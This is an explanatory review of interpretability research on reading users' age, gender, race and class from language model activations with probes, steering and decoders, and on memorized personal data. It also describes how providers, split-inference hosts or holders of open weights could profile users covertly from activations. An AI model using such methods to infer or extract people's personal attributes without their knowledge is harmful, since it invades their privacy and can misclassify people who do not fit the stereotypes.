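# Reading user attributes and private information from language model internals

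## How a model's activations are read and changed, and who has access to them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Gemini use such a model to reply to messages. To produce each reply, the model computes millions of intermediate numbers, and researchers have found that some of them correlate with facts about the user, such as age, gender, education and income. The model also stores details about people, famous or not, who appeared in the text it learned from. Interpretability, the study of the inside of neural networks, has tools for reading both kinds of information, and the basic ones use fairly simple arithmetic.

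### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-OSS 20B, a mid-sized open model, uses 2,880 numbers per token and has 24 layers (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*).

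Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which it uses to choose the next token.

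Each layer adds its output to the stream, so what it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a message can hold traces of a job or a name that the user mentioned many lines earlier. This is why people who look for user attributes usually record only the last token's vector.

The numbers in the stream are activations. The model computes them afresh for every input, and GPT-OSS 20B produces about seven million for a message of 100 tokens, counting one vector per token per layer. Weights are the numbers the layers use to compute activations. GPT-OSS 20B has roughly 20 billion weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user. Concerns about being profiled during a conversation are therefore about activations, while concerns that a model learned your address from an old web page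 are about weights.

### Reading with a probe

A linear probe turns one activation vector into one number between 0 and 1. Write h for the activations at some layer and token. The probe has one coefficient for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The product w·h multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds the results, and the sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The vector w belongs to the probe and is separate from the model's own weights.

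Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token and a probe for "this user is over 64". For one token, the activations are h = (2, −1), and the probe has weights w = (0.8, 0.3) and bias b = −0.5. Then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) ≈ 0.69, so the probe estimates a 69% chance that the user is over 64.

To find w and b, a researcher collects conversations with users of known age, runs them through the model, saves h for each one, and uses a standard fitting procedure to find the values that best separate the age groups. This doesn't change the model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used the same formula without the b, on vectors of 5,120 numbers from Meta's open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. Labelled conversations with real people were scarce, so they had language models play the users. After the last user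 message they added an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, or education), and read the vector at its final token. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, uses these probes to show users what the model infers about them.

Probes often use a weighted sum because many researchers work from the hypothesis that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations, and a weighted sum measures how far h extends in one direction. A more powerful classifier might also compute the user's age from scraps of wording in h, whereas a weighted sum can only pick up what h already contains in a simple form. Even so, the 0.69 is an outsider's estimate rather than the model's belief, and the model may compute nothing that corresponds to it. A probe that does well on new conversations shows that information about age is present in h at that point, but it does not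 show whether any later layer uses that information.

### Changing the activations

Steering means adding a vector to h while the model runs, so that every later layer works from the altered numbers. In the toy case, w has length √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.854. Move h one unit in the direction opposite to w. The activations become roughly (1.06, −1.35), the sum w·h + b drops from 0.8 to about −0.05, and the reading falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The probe can no longer tell which side of 64 the user is on. A step at right angles to w would have left the reading at 0.69, so other information can sit in other directions without disturbing this one. (Erasure removes the whole component of h along w, after which this probe returns 0.38 for everybody.)

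The algebra guarantees the drop in the reading, so the drop isn't evidence that the replies change. Chen and colleagues tested the replies by adding N·v to the activations in layers 20 to 29 of LLaMa2Chat-13B, where v is a direction and N = 8 is the strength, and repeating the addition until the reply was complete. Steering worked better when v was the w of a probe fitted to the end of the user's own message than when it was the w of the most accurate probe, which was fitted to the appended sentence. The probe fitted to the user's message read gender slightly less accurately (91% against 94%), but with GPT-4 as the judge, the altered replies matched the intended gender on 93% of the test questions, against 80% for the more accurate probe. There were only 30 questions, so the gap amounts to four of them, but the order was the same for age, education and socioeconomic status. This suggests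 that how accurately a direction reads an attribute is an imperfect guide to how well it steers it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using. Steering shows that changing the activations can alter the reply, but it takes more work to show that the unedited model was relying on the same route.

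### Decoders and sparse autoencoders

A probe answers one question, fixed in advance, whereas a decoder is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, built a decoder by copying the model under study and feeding activations from the original's middle layers into the bottom of the copy. They trained the copy on 16,732 examples with questions and answers. One of their sample questions asks what biases the model has of the user. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of publicly released decoders in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

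Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without first choosing what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of the open Gemma 3 models, so anyone can browse their features. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a feature can predict well, or work well for steering, without being part of the computation the model performs.

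### Who can see what

All of these methods require h, which most people never have access to. The usual terms for levels of access come from security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some activations or token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including the activations and weights, which are the parts that matter for personal information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

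| Who | Conversation text | Token probabilities | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a chat product | Their own | No | No | No |
| API customer | Whatever passes through its product | Sometimes | No | No |
| Provider of a closed model | Its users' | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Whatever they put in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host in split inference | Not directly | Depends on the set-up | Yes, from the layer where it takes over | Those of its own layers |

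An API customer is a developer or company that sends text to the model through a programming interface, typically to build a product with it. Some interfaces return the probability of each token along with the reply. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify these probabilities as grey-box access and warn that analysts can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its vectors. The probabilities are a poor substitute for h for reading user attributes, because they show only the output of the last step.

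A provider can run probes on live conversations, and at least one does. According to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team at Google added probes to production deployments of Gemini. Google could use the same access to run a probe for income or age, though it would have to train the probe on different data.

Split inference is the odd case. The client runs the first few layers on its own machine and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. According to *What Does the Server See?* (2026), those activations are the only information about the client's input that the server observes. This sounds private, and it does keep the words themselves off the server. But activations are exactly what a probe takes as input, so the host could estimate a user's age without recovering a single word. It may recover the words too: *LLM-Redactor*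 (2026) notes that inversion, the reconstruction of the text from activations, sometimes works. (A company that hosts an entire open-weight model for others is in a different position, because it receives the text and computes everything itself.)

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its weights but not other people's conversations. They can use the model to compute activations for any text they have. If they have a transcript of someone's conversation, they can run it through their own copy of the model and probe the resulting activations, even if the person was talking to a different model.

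Outside researchers mostly lack the access to closed models' internals that providers have. Charnock and colleagues report that even the external evaluators who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities often have only black-box access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti probed four open models but could study GPT-5 only through its replies. In one exception, *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), several of whom were at Anthropic, trained a decoder for the company's closed model Claude Haiku 3.5. Still, most public evidence about what models internally represent about their users comes from open models. Applying it to the commercial products most people use is an extrapolation, though it may well be a good one.

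### Inferred attributes and memorized facts

A model infers attributes of the person in the current conversation, rightly or wrongly, from what that person has typed, and holds them in its activations. Memorized facts come from the training text and are stored in the weights. They can be about anyone, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Starting a new chat is a rough way to distinguish an inferred attribute from a memorized fact, because only the memorized fact remains. Products with a memory feature complicate this slightly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a figure that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024. A stored name can be added to later conversations as text, and the model then infers gender from it again without any change to the weights.

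Memorized facts also appear in the activations. To use a stored fact, the model has to bring it into the residual stream, where a reader can find it. Karvonen and colleagues recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) had put into a model's weights, even though the prompt didn't contain them. They also worked with models fine-tuned to treat every user as one particular gender. That gender is an attribute of the user, but it came from training rather than from anything the user wrote. The distinction therefore depends on where the information came from, not on whom it describes or where a researcher reads it.

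An inferred attribute might be the gender of a user who mentions working as a nurse and asks how to negotiate a raise. The message doesn't mention gender, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a stated occupation shifts the activations in line with the share of women in that job, so a probe would probably read the user as a woman, even if he is a man. A memorized fact might be a woman's phone number that was on a club's website years ago, on a page that ended up in the training data. If a stranger types her name and the words "phone number", the model could complete the line correctly.

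## Probing for age, gender, race and class, and what the wording alone predicts

The probes behind TalkTuner identified simulated users' age group with 98% accuracy, gender with 94%, education with 96% and socioeconomic status with 97%. Chen and colleagues took these scores as evidence that LLaMa2Chat-13B has an internal model of its user. LLaMa2Chat-13B is several generations old, but researchers still cite and re-analyse the result. Its interpretation depends heavily on where the conversations came from.

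### Users written to fit a label

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write about 13,900 conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. In each request, they named the user's attribute and told the model to make it evident in the conversation. For gender, the instruction was "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender", and about a quarter of the gender requests included a suggestion that users might reveal their gender in how they refer to themselves or their partners. A third of the education requests included a note that the user might talk about a diploma or degree.

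As a check, GPT-4 guessed the attributes from the finished conversations. Its guesses matched the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues then fitted probes at every layer on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They had also planned a non-binary category, but dropped it because gender identity was mixed up with sexual orientation in both the conversations and the resulting probes.

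Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues read as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would rise even if attention brought in only traces of individual words. The probes read the last token of the appended sentence, which is the same word in every conversation. Before the first attention step, that token's vector holds almost nothing about the user, so accuracy has to start low and rise as attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

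### Training on statements, testing on hints

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor) outright, then tested them on a different kind of cue. The training prompts also mentioned somebody else with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes had to learn which attributes belonged to the user. A quarter of the prompts were in languages other than English. The four models were Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2 1B from the United States.

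They scored the probes by AUC, which for gender is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the three attributes, the probes reached at least 0.99 on the three larger models and 0.92 on OLMo. These high scores are unsurprising because the prompts contain the answers.

Another test used messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a taste. On Magistral, the same probes reached 0.989 for the gender that US Census records associate with a first name and 0.984 for the race associated with a last name. For 50 occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' readings with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

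| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The results for tastes were similar. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had rated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, by how masculine, how Black or White and how upper-class they seemed. GPT-OSS's readings put 80% of the item pairs in the same order as the survey for gender and race, and 68% for class, where chance would give 50%. For class, clothes (51%) and music (53%) were barely above chance.

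OLMo's makers publish its training text, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look there for the source of these associations. They searched a sample of 10 billion tokens for mentions of jobs and sports, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the people who did them. The share of women in the text correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. The associations probably come from the training text, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it.

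These results are averages, so a probe that classifies every plumber as a man matches the labor statistics well but is wrong about every woman who is a plumber. The job results might also come from the words themselves. "Nanny" might push the activations in the female direction because the word has feminine associations, as it does in older word-embedding models, without the model inferring anything about the user. The test messages always gave the job to the user, so they can't separate the two explanations, but a message like "my neighbour is a nanny" could.

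Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested career advice. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests that began "as a man" or "as a woman". They then removed the gender and added a sport to the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), as if the product had remembered this detail about the user. GPT-5 had to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job. When the probes classified the sport as male, it chose the male job 82.7% of the time.

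For sports that the probes read as female, the figure is 62.5%, but the paper is unclear about what it counts. The text suggests male jobs again, while the chart's caption suggests jobs that match the stereotype, which here would be female ones. The sport shifted the advice by about 20 percentage points if the figure counts male jobs, and by about 45 if it counts female jobs. When told the user's gender directly, GPT-OSS scored 68.1% and 61.8% on the same measure.

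A remembered sport changed GPT-5's advice, even though the model declined to take gender into account when asked. This doesn't show that GPT-5 inferred a gender. It could have linked boxing directly to carpentry because both are physical, and outsiders can't inspect its activations to check.

### What word counts predict

The main objection to the role-play results comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026), a single-author preprint. Garg predicted the labels of the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released without using a language model. Like the probes, Garg's classifier was linear, but it used weighted counts of words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters as input.

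| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Chen and colleagues' probe | Word counts (95% interval) | Word counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% (97–99) | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% (89–94) | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% (96–98) | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% (95–98) | 90% |

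All four probe scores fall inside the interval for word counts. The probes that Chen and colleagues fitted to the end of the user's message steered the model better but scored slightly below word counts on every attribute.

Garg's proposal is to read any probe score against two reference points. Let T be the thing to predict, O some restricted information and I the full input. The floor is the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O alone:

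floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. A probe with score R recovers this fraction of the headroom:

U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy for all three scores. The floor has a looser meaning for conversations, because O is the wording, which in principle contains everything the model receives. The floor here is the score a simple classifier can reach from the wording with the same training labels, and the headroom is what the model could add from its own knowledge or computation. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling here and sets it to 1.

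For gender, the floor is 0.92, so the headroom is 0.08. The probe scored 0.94, which gives U = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25 (0.27 with Garg's unrounded figures), so the probe seems to recover a quarter of the headroom. The interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and across that range U would fall from 0.45 to zero. Chen and colleagues tested gender on 480 conversations, so the two-point gap between the probe and the floor is about ten conversations. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison for these probes and treats U as too unstable to interpret.

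The simulated users' messages contain the cues, since a classifier given only those messages was 91% to 98% accurate. Accuracy fell when Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, and Garg infers that part of the cue is the writing style of the model that generated the text. This explanation fits poorly for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations got only 77%, barely better than the one trained on GPT-3.5's. LLaMa2Chat seems to have written users whose gender was harder to tell. Its conversations would test the probe better, since the probe could beat the text classifier by up to 23 points instead of 8, but Garg gives no probe score for them.

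Garg also applied the test to well-known probes that read whether a statement is true, and they passed easily. Trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, these probes reached 97%, while a classifier that saw only the wording got 49%. The method therefore identifies cases where the text already reveals the answer, as these conversations were written to do, and doesn't discredit probing in general.

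### How far the objection reaches

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies can't establish whether the model has a user model. A model that represented its user perfectly would also score about 98% on these conversations. To find out, researchers need text whose wording doesn't make the attribute obvious, or a test of whether a probe trained on one kind of wording works on another.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes come close to the second. A word-count classifier trained on "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" has learned nothing about "plumber" or "hairdresser", so it should do little better than chance on messages that mention only a job. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report no such baseline, and Garg didn't examine their probes, but wording alone seems unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.87 with the labor statistics. The link between the job and the gender has to come from the model.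 This counters the objection that probes only pick up words from their training prompts. It doesn't show how well they would do on actual users, because researchers wrote the test messages too.

Chen and colleagues tested their gender probes on real people's writing, using Reddit comments rather than chatbot conversations. They gave LLaMa2Chat five comments from each of 3,044 users whose profile labels showed their gender. Without retraining, the probe fitted to the appended sentence reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on men and on women) of 85%, and the one fitted to the end of the user's message reached 70%. The 85% is probably the study's best evidence that the probe had learned more than the habits of GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat. A word-count classifier trained on the role-played conversations and tested on the same comments would show how much more the probe had learned,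 but neither Chen and colleagues nor Garg report one.

Probing is harder on real chatbot conversations. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained new probes for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. The 8,011 conversations from PRISM were with people in 75 countries, and the 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset were with people in India and the United States. They scored the probes by macro F1, which is the average of a separate score for each group. A group's score falls both when the probe misses members and when it wrongly includes other people.

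With all the groups included, the best scores were around 0.4. With two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 0.5, the best scores were around 0.7, even though some of the pairs were extremes, such as people aged 18–24 against people over 55. The probes did best on English proficiency. They mostly beat both random guessing and a baseline that always names the largest group, but their scores were far below 98%.

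These results are evidence against any claim that a model can work out who you are from one ordinary chat. They don't show whether the model represents its users poorly or the chats reveal little about them. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment conversations opened with a ready-made prompt, such as a request for cafés in an Indian city, and people may reveal very little when they follow up on one, so the ceiling, in Garg's terms, may be low. The floor is also unknown, because Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't compare the probes with word counts. Topic could account for some of the 0.7. In PRISM, for example, younger users talked about job hunting more often than older ones.

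For longer records, evidence suggests that a language model can infer user attributes more accurately than simple text features allow. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that openly stated things like age or gender, then used Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. Its F1 scores, weighted by group size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, all higher than those of a baseline built on text features. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for gender and country.

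This shows what a model can extract from real users' text when asked. Zaman and Garimella didn't look at activations, so it doesn't show that a model infers the same things unprompted while helping with an email. The errors were also uneven across groups. Llama mistook half of the women for men and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. It tended to take technical subjects as a sign that a user was male, and up-to-date interests as a sign that a user was young. A readout with good average accuracy can therefore work mainly for people who fit the stereotype.

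Causal tests check whether a probe's direction affects the model's output or is only a pattern that the researcher found in its activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added their directions to the activations and asked the model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether they lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. The answers shifted steadily as the added direction got stronger. Chen and colleagues' steering also changed ordinary advice. These results show that the directions affect what the model says, which comparing a probe's accuracy with word counts can't show. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's questions all asked for guesses about the user, where a user attribute is most likely to matter. Steering also can't show that a probe's reading of any particular user was right.

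### Results that depend on the cue

Researchers convey a user's gender to a model through names, jobs, writing style or plain statements, and tend to report the result as a finding about gender whichever cue they use. But the result can depend heavily on the cue. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used one probing method on one model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 2,068 texts. A probe distinguished language associated with women from language associated with men with 98.8% accuracy, while the gender of the name signed at the end of the message was predicted with at most 71.7% accuracy. Either result could be reported as "the model represents gender", but the two probes would give different answers for a man who writes in a style associated with women.

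In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on over ten million replies from seven models, instead of on activations. They conveyed age, gender or race in six ways: a name or an explicit statement, each in either the system prompt or the user's message, and a previous conversation from either a real person or a language model. The tasks included answering medical, legal and salary questions, checking medical claims, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute, and writing about political issues.

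Overall, the cues looked almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because answers vary mostly with the question, and every cue came with the same questions. Weeber and colleagues then checked whether the groups got significantly different results for each of 24 combinations of task and attribute. The groups differed in 1 combination with a name in the system prompt, in 20 with an explicit statement in the user's message, and in 9 with real conversation histories, the most natural cue. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9.

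On the personal disputes and the political writing, the gap between Black and White users that appeared with conversation histories also reversed direction when users stated their race. A researcher who tested only one of these cues could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on which one they chose. However, there were only five histories for each group, and Weeber and colleagues didn't control what they were about, so some of the difference may be due to topic.

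Weeber and colleagues suggest that models don't connect a name or a conversation history to their internal representation of a stated attribute. For names, this seems to conflict with the results of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose probes were trained on stated attributes and then predicted gender from first names almost perfectly. The two results are compatible if a name changes the model's activations without changing its answer. Weeber and colleagues measured only answers, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested names in short messages in which the user had just introduced themselves. In a long request about something else, the name may affect the activations much less, or it may not be useful for the answer.

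## Who the user is, who the model takes the user to be, and what it says when asked

Someone who says "the model thinks this user is a woman" might be describing a change in the model's answers or a reading from its activations. These and other measurements may disagree with each other or with the user's actual gender.

Take the nurse who asks how to negotiate a raise, and suppose he is a man. This table gives made-up results for him.

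| Quantity | How to find it | Result for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| True attribute | Ask the user | Man |
| Decodable attribute | Run a probe or decoder on the activations | Woman, 80% |
| Stated answer | Ask the model what gender the user is | "I can't tell from our conversation" |
| Revealed belief | Ask something whose answer depends on gender, such as what to wear to the meeting | The model suggests a blouse, so woman |

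Here the model is wrong about its user, and asking it would not have uncovered the mistake. If it had recommended a suit and tie, the probe would still have read "woman", but that information would not have visibly affected the advice. Which measurement matters depends on the purpose. An advertiser wants the true attribute, whereas a user who wants to know how the model is treating them needs the revealed belief.

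In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce define a revealed belief as the attribute that a model's later answers presuppose. They argue that a readout should match the model's assumptions even when these are wrong, because the assumptions shape its replies.

### Exposing an assumption with follow-up questions

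Let x be a conversation and z₁, …, zₖ a set of follow-up questions. The model M answers each one separately:

yᵢ = M([x; zᵢ])

where [x; zᵢ] is the conversation with the question added at the end. A second language model reads each answer and gives a probability to every value of the attribute, including "none of the above". The average of these probabilities is the revealed belief. Suppose the second model gives "woman" 0.9 for the nurse's clothing advice and 0.6 for a short biography, and gives "man" 0.05 and 0.3. The averages are 0.75 and 0.175, so the revealed belief is "woman".

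The follow-up questions need care because an answer can reflect the topic of the conversation rather than what the model assumes about the user. In the example that opens the study, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, and the model quotes the euro. Choi and colleagues infer that the model takes the user to be French, and add that it also answers "what is the capital" with "Paris". But a model that only assumed the conversation was still about France would give both answers to a tourist from Brazil. Another of their questions, where to renew a driver's license, works better because people usually renew one where they live.

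### Training a decoder on revealed beliefs

Asking several extra questions after every conversation is slow, so Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the revealed belief from activations. Its training data, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often the user exercises. Each example pairs a system prompt that indicates the attribute with a user message whose answer should depend on it. In one example, the system prompt states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat.

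Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B answered each example twice, and GPT-4.1-mini judged what the answers assumed. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the intended value was the most probable and the system prompt had raised its probability by more than one percentage point. They added the second condition because the model has defaults, such as assuming that users are American. About 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed, and about 110,000 of 422,000 passed for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

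The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study, as in the LatentQA method of Pan and colleagues. The original model processes an example, and the software records the model's activations at the tokens of the user's message. It skips the system prompt because the decoder could read off the answer there. The decoder then receives a row of question marks, one for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The software replaces the decoder's activations at the question marks with the recorded ones, a step called patching. Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the decoder answers correctly.

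One version of the decoder reads activations from a single middle layer, layer 15 in the 8B model, and receives them at its own bottom layer. Another reads activations from every layer and receives each layer's activations at the same depth. Choi and colleagues kept six attributes, including gender and age, out of the main training runs to test whether the decoder could handle attributes it had not been trained on.

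Choi and colleagues judge a decoder by two criteria. Consistency means its answer matches the revealed belief. Control means that changing the activations until the decoder's answer switches from "woman" to "man" also switches the model's own replies, for instance from dresses to suits. They concede that even a decoder that meets both criteria may not have found the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be well defined.

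### Results on real conversations

Choi and colleagues took their real conversations from PRISM, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, but could measure revealed beliefs only for gender and only in the 8B model. In two follow-up questions, they asked the model for a made-up Wikipedia infobox and obituary for the user. They kept a conversation if both answers implied the same gender, whether or not it was correct.

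The decoder's answer matched the participant's true gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for the model's answer when asked directly, and matched the model's revealed belief in 73%. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the participants' true genders. This is a warning for researchers, who commonly train probes on true labels and then describe the output as what the model believes.

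The comparison with the probe is slightly uneven because the probe read only five tokens after the user's message, while the decoder read the whole message. The probe did have the advantage of training on PRISM itself. More seriously, Choi and colleagues compare the decoder with probes and with asking the model, but not with a constant guess. If the model took 70% of these users to be men, for example, a decoder that always answered "man" would score 70%.

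The 70B model had no usable revealed beliefs, so its decoder could be scored only against true gender. The decoder scored 0.47, while asking the model scored 0.26 with an open question and 0.06 with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but the low scores come from only two models. A score of 0.06 is far too low for guessing between man and woman, so the model probably avoided both answers. The low scores would then reflect avoidance rather than a lack of information. The decoder's 0.47 is not impressive either, because if nearly all the participants were men or women, always naming the more common gender would be right about half the time or more.

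Asking the model directly worked better for less sensitive attributes. The 8B model often answered well when given multiple-choice options, and even open questions worked better than the decoder for country, occupation and religion in one synthetic dataset. Choi and colleagues suspect that the 8B model's training had not taught it to refuse such questions. The decoder's advantage is therefore clearest for gender, which models are more likely to avoid mentioning.

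### When the question creates the belief

When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Anyone relying on that question would conclude that the model takes nearly every user to be a woman. The researchers found only two questions that worked well for gender in the 8B model, the infobox and the obituary. For other attributes, and for the 70B model, every question they tried was heavily biased.

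Even a balanced question can force the model to make an assumption it had not made before. For example, one PRISM participant asked how to pay off credit card debt. If the model is then asked to write an obituary for the participant, it has to choose a gender because an obituary needs pronouns. The obituary shows which gender the model chooses, but its earlier advice about debt may not have depended on gender.

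The baseline check on SynthSys only partly accounts for defaults. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.90 to the United States without a system prompt, and 0.92 when the system prompt mentions an American user. The example passes, although the system prompt barely changed the probability. PRISM required only that the answers to the two questions agree, which could happen because they share a default.

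Probes have the same problem. *What gives you away*, a forum post, describes a gender probe that gives a neutral question a score of 0.94 for male. The score is 0.95 for "My wife and I", 0.97 for "My husband and I", and 0.996 for "As a dad of three". A score of 0.95 is therefore very weak evidence about a particular user's gender, and anyone who uses this probe needs to look at the change from its default score.

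The filtering also limits what the results cover. SynthSys leaves out every example in which the model assumed something other than the intended value, so the decoder never trains on a clear mistake by the model. The PRISM set keeps the mistakes but leaves out conversations in which the infobox and the obituary disagree. The model may have no settled view of the user in those conversations, and they may be common. The 73% applies to conversations with a fairly consistent revealed belief. A decoder would probably do worse on an unfiltered sample, though it may not be clear what counts as "correct" there.

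Other definitions of belief don't avoid the difficulty. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's multiple-choice answers about the user as its beliefs, and acknowledges that these may also depend on how the questions are asked.

### Why a decoder can read well and steer badly

To test whether they could control what the model wrote, Choi and colleagues used the decoder to work out how to change its activations. They started with messages that hint at an attribute, such as one from a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew, followed by a request for the infobox. They chose a new value for the attribute, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and had GPT-5.1 write ten questions and answers that fitted it. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give those answers, patched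 the result into the original model, and checked what it wrote.

Both decoders soon gave the new answer. The model's own output followed more gradually with the decoder that reads every layer and changed much less with the one that reads only layer 15, even though the two decoders read attributes about equally well.

Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference. The original hint may survive in the layers below the edit. When the model writes its reply, each layer's attention uses the representation of the user's message at that same layer. A change at layer 15 can't affect what the earlier layers pass on, so the reply could still pick up Switzerland from them.

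Another possible explanation is that the 20 adjustment steps find whatever change most easily alters the decoder's answer, even if that change has little effect on the original model. A further experiment favours this explanation. Choi and colleagues built a decoder that reads keys and values, the quantities that later tokens draw on through attention, at every layer. Editing these should remove the original hint from every layer, yet steering with this decoder worked about as badly as steering with the one that reads only layer 15.

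The decoders' training data also affected reading and steering. Decoders trained on Pan and colleagues' more general questions read the attributes in these messages almost perfectly, but steered worse than decoders trained on SynthSys. Leaving the SynthSys examples unfiltered made reading somewhat worse and steering almost no different. The TalkTuner probes showed a similar mismatch between reading and steering.

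The layer-15 decoder did well when a separate method chose the edit. Choi and colleagues used this method to find neurons that push the infobox towards a particular country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. As they increased these neurons' activations, the country in the infobox changed, and both decoders' answers changed with it. Neither decoder was trained on such edits.

The words of the message stayed the same throughout, so Garg's objection about wording doesn't apply here. But the neurons might represent France in general rather than mark the user as French, and the infobox would name France in either case.

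### Decoders that show what they rely on

A LatentQA decoder gives an answer without showing what the answer is based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds an encoder between the activations and the decoder. For every token, the encoder scores 32,768 directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 with the highest scores. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions.

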